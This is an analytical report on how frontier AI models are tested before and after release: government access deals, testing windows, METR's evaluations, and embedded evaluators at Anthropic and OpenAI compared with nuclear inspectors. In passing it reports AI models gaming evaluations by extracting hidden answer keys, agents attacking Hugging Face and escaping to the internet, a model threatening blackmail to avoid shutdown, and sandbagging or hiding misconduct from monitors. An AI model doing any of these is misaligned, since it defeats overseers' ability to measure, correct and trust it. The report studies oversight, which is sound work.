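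The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times relayed on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

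Seventeen days passed between Kelly's article and Narayan's announcement. That is quick for diplomacy, but testers often get less notice than that before a release, so a company could have launched a model in that time without the institute seeing it.

The US centre is part of the Commerce Department and also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none. With safeguards in place, testers can learn how well a model refuses dangerous requests, but not what it could do for someone who got around those refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

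The centre has few resources for this. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April its new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices, which critics fear could lead to softened findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. (The government has meanwhile renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

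The United States has a second route for testing models, through its intelligence services. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that officials have to share results with developers only "as appropriate", and that the order does not give officials a deadline for responding.

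The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had still not published the framework on 10 September, 100 days after the signing.

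METR has no government backing, but it publishes more about the terms of its testing. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR used both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and answered its questions about risk. METR accessed the model through OpenAI's servers and signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

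METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The extracts define confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released to the public. Versions with fewer safeguards are usually the most informative to test and the least likely to be released, so under these terms their test results could stay confidential even after the product's release. One extract lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade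 secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, though some decline payment.

A developer can release a model even if a tester objects. The British and American bodies can warn the company and their own governments, and METR can publish what its agreement allows. Even the new executive order creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to Tom's Hardware. Testers rely on the developer's willingness to listen, and perhaps on its fear of bad publicity.

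### How long testers get

Outside reviewers across the industry have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. One of the shorter periods was for OpenAI's Astra, one of the most capable models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

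| Arrangement | Time |
|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of Astra, 2026 | 4 business days |
| Notice that outside evaluators often get, according to Palisade Research | 10 to 14 days |
| Outside review of OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, 2025 | Several weeks |
| Period that AEF-1 describes as often necessary | At least 20 business days |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days |
| Rejected draft of the order, May 2026 | Up to 90 days |

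METR could not have finished even its time-horizon test in the time SecureBio had. Finding a problem is also only part of the response delay. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release. For example, if testers need 8 days to find a weakness, the company needs 4 to confirm it and 6 to repair it, and the testers need 3 to check the repair, the whole process takes 21 days. With 14 days' notice, the company would have to postpone the launch or ship a model with a known fault.

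Postponing a release hurts a developer because a leading model typically keeps its lead for only about seven weeks. A 30-day review would use up more than half of that time, and a 90-day review would outlast it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials pushed to cut the 90 days in the draft order to 14, and these short leads may be why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators work in such a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

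A short test is riskier when the developer is about to publish a model's weights than when it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can add restrictions later. The US centre's agreements also provide for testing after release.

Defenders can also use the time before release to repair the weaknesses that a new model would expose. Narayan said that the British government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Thirty days of early access would have been too short for a typical repair at the old speed, but would now leave three weeks to spare if testers found the weakness on the first day.

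### Tests that models outgrow

More testing time helps only if the test can still measure the model. METR calls measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Passing one more of those 5 raises a model's score on them by 20 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. METR detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of the tests it was meant to pass without seeing. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

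| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends on a scoring rule. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress. Neither extreme is obviously right. A model that breaks into the answer key has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill, and it might have done the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Excluding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

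METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was probably sensible for Sol, but the method is weakest for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind an overseer would most want to catch.

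The UK institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Within three months, it cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which means the length grows 5.9 times in a year rather than 2.8 times. Two further models then exceeded the faster trend. The institute needed results from later models to tell whether these two marked another acceleration or were just unusually good at hacking. A government that had based its cyber defence budget on the first estimate would already have been underestimating how fast models were improving.

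Such measurements still help estimate the time left to act. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So when testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have only four months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

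### A trial in a biology laboratory

Some questions need slower methods. A model can answer written questions about biology very well and still be little help to someone who has never grown cells in a laboratory. Researchers ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, one group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had the internet but no AI models. In the results, released in February 2026, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

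If the two groups were about equal in size, that was four people against five, few enough for chance to have a large effect on the result. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points fewer completions to 6 points more, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. But well over 90% of both groups failed to finish, which rules out AI having turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

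An official reading the trial in February 2026 therefore had good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage at this work. That evidence was especially useful if high scores on written tests had suggested otherwise. But the trial provided little evidence about people with some training, or about whether the models increased risk modestly. Even a modest increase could matter a great deal if enough people tried.

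Eight months after the trial began, the official also had newer models to decide about. Over that period, the length of software tasks that models could complete would have quadrupled if it doubled every four months, or slightly more than doubled if it doubled every seven. Nobody knows whether practical help in a laboratory improves nearly as fast. It might improve much more slowly, because hands-on skill is hard to convey in text, but the trial could not settle that either.

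The delay would have mattered less if the study had found that mid-2025 models gave a large advantage. Their successors are unlikely to be less helpful unless developers restrict them, so that result would have been a reason to worry about the successors too. Finding no large advantage is much weaker evidence about the successors. Slow research is therefore better at confirming a danger than at clearing new models, which is what a developer wants from a test before release.

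Researchers could shorten the delay by publishing interim results, or by keeping a laboratory and a procedure ready for each new generation of models. They would still need people to spend weeks at the bench, because cells take the same time to grow however fast the model is.

### Whether results hold outside the test

Some critics doubt that even a prompt and careful test shows much about how a model behaves outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure" that results apply beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Testing whole systems, or many agents working together, adds more variation. The Hugging Face attack depended on agents leaving messages for one another, so a test of a single agent could easily have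 missed it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could pretend to be less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it expects someone to be watching. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", according to a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. METR also had limited access to information about o3. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but when METR did this with Sol, it found substantial reasoning about the test environment. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

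Researchers can mislead themselves too. In July 2025 staff at the UK institute criticised tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly pursues aims its users would not want. They compared some of this work to 1970s studies of chimpanzees, in which excited researchers read too much into anecdotes about sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports their complaints that many studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that people often exaggerated the results.

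In an Anthropic study from that year, researchers put models in an invented situation where a man planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, explained that the team had closed off the model's other options one by one until the harmful act looked like its best choice, although it could always have accepted being replaced. An experiment like this can show that a model is capable of a harmful act, but not how likely the act is in ordinary use, which matters more for a decision about release.

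Some researchers in the criticized field replied that the criticism did not apply to all of it, as the institute's staff had acknowledged. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design. But he argued that capabilities change so quickly that the field also needs faster, less rigorous exploration. The biology trial supports his argument. It had a control group, but by the time its results appeared, they described an earlier generation of models.

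Testers such as Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, also defend imperfect measurement as among the best evidence available. Despite his doubts, Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to further any very long-term goal.

Repeating a flawed test can also show the direction of change. Suppose a test always exaggerates a model's time horizon by the same factor c. If the true horizons of two successive models are h₁ and h₂, the tester measures ch₁ and ch₂, and

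ch₂ / ch₁ = h₂ / h₁

Because the error cancels, the tester can misjudge both models' abilities and still correctly measure how much better the second one is. This is a good reason to trust trend estimates as long as c stays about the same. But if a new model cheats much more than the last, as Sol did, or becomes better at recognising tests, testers can mistake a change in its honesty for a change in its ability.

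It is harder to establish whether outside tests have changed releases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but this does not show that the vulnerabilities were fixed. The effect of one outside review is well documented. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. In response, OpenAI changed the final retraining process and explained why it rejected some of their suggestions.

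That review was concurrent oversight in a useful sense, because it came before a step OpenAI could not reverse. It changed the test, but there is no sign that it changed the decision to publish.

The better evidence that tests can stop a release comes from companies' own testing. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it internally. For the earlier Astra model, OpenAI tightened its isolation, encrypted checkpoints and began requiring an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI says it strengthened protections because Astra reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, and it does not credit an outside tester. Developers do act on test results, but in the public record outsiders play a smaller part in these decisions than defenders of independent testing might hope.

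METR's work on Sol also shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported other misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct too. Within weeks, agents including Sol attacked Hugging Face during evaluations. The internal monitoring that METR had praised did not cover those evaluations.

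If a later model misbehaves less, its developer may have made it safer or may have trained it to hide misconduct better. METR considers it impossible to distinguish the two through traditional pre-release testing, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

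## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Most outside testers get a model near the end of its development, but an embedded evaluator could follow it through training and ask engineers why they changed something.

Working inside an AI company could help outside evaluators tell a safer model from one that hides its misconduct better, which METR had difficulty doing when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of its tasks in March and 1% in April. An evaluator who has only the April model cannot know why the rate fell, but one inside the company can look up what changed. If the engineers removed impossible tasks that had provoked the cheating, the improvement is probably genuine. If they penalised the model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating,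 it may just have learned not to mention it.

METR had already tried an approach between the two kinds of testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR intended to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

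In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. They would start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They also argue that a company can protect its secrets better when evaluators work inside it, under its own security controls.

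### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He made this the first step of a plan for slowing AI development and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

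Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement with a looser clause on outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On either description, a company could probably satisfy the Accord by commissioning a short audit, which would be much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

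### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

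The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models' neural networks. The last restriction is the most likely to hinder an evaluation. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share design details, after an internal review, when an assessment depends on them. The team also has to keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

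This worry is unlikely to go away. METR has since agreed to work inside OpenAI too, and if only a few organisations can do this kind of assessment, the same ones will keep working inside rival companies. Each company then has a commercial reason to withhold information from the evaluators best able to understand it.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions within narrow categories it set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what was removed. Days before the agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

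Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. The company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. The highest level, where METR is, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after that review.

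The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a different question, about financial independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both partners expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. But it will pay Accenture itself, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although it accepts access and computing credits from the companies.

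The programme's first important public result was METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, which must have begun before the October announcement for the report to come out in November. The report described conditions in October only weeks later, which is fast for outside research. Anthropic's right to redact was narrow, but it still allowed the company to remove the most important evidence.

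### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations and negotiated separate terms with each.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Its subject is subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models trying to undermine the alignment of themselves or their successors, or the mechanisms that control them. In September it had proposed, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that evaluators should take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI it will examine four:

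- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If a model could plan subversion without leaving traces in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would provide very little reassurance. There is also some reason for concern about training. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user asked for. This is not subversion, but it may give a model a reason to deceive the grader.

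One confirmed case would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but no finite search can prove it. If a fraction p of transcripts contains an attempt, somebody who reads n transcripts at random has this chance of coming across at least one:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one in 35,000 of its own transcripts. If attempts at subversion were equally rare, Apollo would need to read about 105,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of encountering one, even if it never overlooked an attempt. Searching for suspicious records would be quicker than reading at random, but only for kinds of subversion that the evaluators had thought of.

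An evaluator's findings also depend on who chooses the transcripts. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may see training code, data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. If an attempt happened in a month outside the agreement, Apollo could not find it in the records it is allowed to see.

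METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms in his newsletter thezvi, reports that METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records for that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, but in November they had not yet settled its scope.

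OpenAI tests its models after training for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and Transluce will assess whether those tests are good enough and broad enough. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read unedited reasoning, many transcripts from past training and evaluation, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

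Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct them. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

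| Assessor | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Broad; staff encouraged to share | None | No company veto; narrow redactions | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, periods and questions | Approved employees | Paid | Two reports, subject to redaction | None announced |
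| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Checkpoints and records from one large run | Not given | None | Subject to redaction | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Approved researchers | None | Own report, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models | None announced |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Inner workings of models in training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Paid | Some findings; reports mainly to OpenAI | None announced |

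Some of this improves on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when METR had only remote access. The new assessors will work on site with internal material that outsiders have rarely seen, and no law required OpenAI to let them in.

### Redactions, attestations and disputes

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but has agreed not to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects what readers can judge for themselves. Transluce has similar rights and will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI granted or refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to refuse access without the public knowing.

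Apart from the redaction rights, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public will see results only for products it can already use.

The rules on conversations with employees are stricter still. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, which means confirming it in the company's own name. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored an alert in October, and Apollo cannot find the alert in the logs it is allowed to see, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

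There is a fair reason for such a rule, since employees misremember things or know only part of a story, and Wijk and colleagues misread a basic fact about the July attack until their third visit to OpenAI. But attestation is least useful when the employee and the company disagree, which is when the public would most want to hear from the employee. When asked for attestation, the company also learns what somebody has been talking about, and in a small team it may easily guess who.

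OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may approach. When someone outside that group contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This might well deter an employee from bringing them a complaint about a manager.

Transluce takes disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This route may matter more than the publication rights, because the committee, unlike the assessors, can halt a release. However, the committee's members are part-time and may struggle to follow up a technical warning.

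### What METR asked for

On 14 October, before OpenAI announced anything, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure for independent experiments, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions and including training code and the company's simulation tools. It also envisaged a broad survey of misalignment across a developer's agents and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

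OpenAI agreed to the single training run. In a footnote to its announcement, it acknowledges that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR may still learn much from the run, since OpenAI found earlier that training had reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the attack in July. But the choice leaves out many incidents if California's attorney general is right. ITPro reports that in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI that month, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

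None of the four assignments focuses on what internal agents are allowed to do, either, although Charnock and colleagues had named this as one of the three areas to start with. Weak restrictions on agents' permissions let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May and again in July.

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to actually be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messaging system. Mowshowitz objected that no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce may come closer to this in early 2027, when it hopes to spend about eight weeks on a follow-up that includes how test results inform release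 decisions. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say over much of what they could examine.

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for the investigators. As Mowshowitz understands it, the stated reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. That seems likely even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share much less than they are allowed to.

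Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

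The access may well be deep in places, but it is hard to call it employee-like when Transluce, one of the four, says its own is not. The lack of standards does not explain much, since Anthropic also had none to follow when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. Security is a better argument for limiting access, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak or lose something, and OpenAI had just had several security failures. But security does not explain restrictions on talking to employees who already know the information.

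### Whether findings could arrive in time

The case for embedding evaluators depends on when they report their findings. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all of OpenAI's delay was the time it took to notice and understand the signs. Evaluators already inside the company could shorten that time, but they have no say in what the company then decides or does.

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. If the responders had discussed this on the company's messaging system, an evaluator with access broad enough to read those messages might have asked why the run was still going. An evaluator who could speak only to approved researchers would probably not have heard about it, since nobody could have known in advance to put those responders on the list.

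Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the best placed to change a run in progress. It can report a problem to the engineers as soon as it sees one, and part of its job is to help them correct it. But OpenAI pays Goodfire, and Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI, so outsiders might never find out if the engineers ignored a warning.

METR's findings can affect the large reinforcement learning run only if the run is still under way. OpenAI describes it as the largest "to date", which could mean either a finished run or a live one. If the run is live, METR could find a problem at one checkpoint and OpenAI could change the tasks or scoring before the next. If it has ended, the findings can still affect whether OpenAI uses or releases the model, and how it trains the next one.

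Apollo's four claims differ in the same way. Its work on training incentives will mostly concern training that OpenAI has already done. Internal use is continuous, so if Apollo finds an attempt at subversion there, OpenAI can restrict the agents immediately. But if Apollo waits to share its findings in its reports, the delay could be considerable. Four months from the announcement is mid-March 2027, by which time a measure of capability that doubles every four months would have doubled.

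By design, Transluce studies tests that OpenAI runs after training, so its work comes too late to affect that training. Its six weeks of work end in mid-January 2027, and any redactions would take additional time. Better tests could help with OpenAI's later releases.

Charnock and colleagues recommend quarterly reports, but a problem that appears just after one report could wait three months for the next. That is longer than the 60 days OpenAI had to prevent the leak from Hugging Face. The public can learn from quarterly reports whether a company is generally careful. For urgent problems, evaluators need to reach somebody who can act within hours or days, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues also ask for an escalation route.

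Negotiating access takes time too. Altman made his promise on 12 September, OpenAI announced the terms 65 days later, and Transluce's access was to start about 80 days after the promise. That is longer than a model usually stays in the lead, so a company could gain and lose the lead while still negotiating terms with the evaluators. Evaluators with ongoing access negotiate once, but those working through a series of short pilots may have to negotiate again for each new model or question.

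Ongoing access still depends on the company's consent, and Anthropic could in principle withdraw METR's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed including embedded evaluators in frontier AI legislation, which would legally require his own company and its competitors to provide access.

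## Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

US law already gives outsiders ongoing access to two hazardous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns dedicated teams to large banks. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he promised to let evaluators into Anthropic. The inspectors in both industries work for agencies with the authority to order changes, which no AI evaluator has. Their history is therefore a guide to what evaluators might achieve if they had that authority, though it did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing in 2023.

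### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Until the late 1970s, federal inspectors visited nuclear plants from regional offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. According to Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997), staff later compared five arrangements, ranging from continued regional visits to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day. They recommended full-time inspectors on site.

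The first 20 resident inspectors at nuclear plants started work in fiscal year 1978. The programme grew faster after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and by 1981 it covered every operating plant. Even so, the government took about seven years to get from the first trial to full coverage.

Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC employs about 150 in all. They routinely read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Federal rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, entitle inspectors to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors also hear safety allegations directly from employees, which OpenAI's rules make difficult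 for its evaluators.

An inspector who finds a significant problem tells both the plant's operators and the NRC's managers. If the problem is serious enough, the agency considers enforcement, which can go as far as ordering a reactor to shut down. The inspector doesn't have to persuade the plant's management to act, because others in the agency can order it to.

Congress worried early on that inspectors who dealt with the same people every day would lose their objectivity. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit was three years at first, rose to five in 1981 and is now seven. Longer stays cut the cost of moving people and preserve knowledge. Government auditors found in 1983 that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant, so a three-year posting left only one or two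 years of full proficiency. A seven-year posting leaves five or six.

Many inspectors did not stay that long. Callan reports that in November 1997 resident inspectors, excluding the more senior ones, had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years. In the preceding fiscal year, 22% of the inspection staff had left the programme, twice the 1994 rate.

AI evaluators face the same trade-off with much less time. A reactor changes little from year to year, so what an inspector learns at the start stays useful. At an AI company, the models, training methods and internal tools may all change within two years. A four-month assignment like Apollo's reduces the risk that evaluators get too friendly with the company, but leaves them little time to understand it.

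On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with related ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps two resident inspectors, but the NRC will do some other inspections remotely. By 2028 plant operators will lead the security drills that the NRC used to run, while the agency observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. CNN's Nilsen wrote that the proposed cuts could allow the industry to police itself more.

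The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that safety has improved since 2000 and that several time-consuming kinds of inspection found very little. It may well be right, but a low count of findings could mean either that plants no longer need so much inspection or that inspection has kept faults down. The cuts also follow a law and an executive order, and independence from the companies does not protect a supervisor from a government that wants lighter supervision.

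### How bank supervisors escalate

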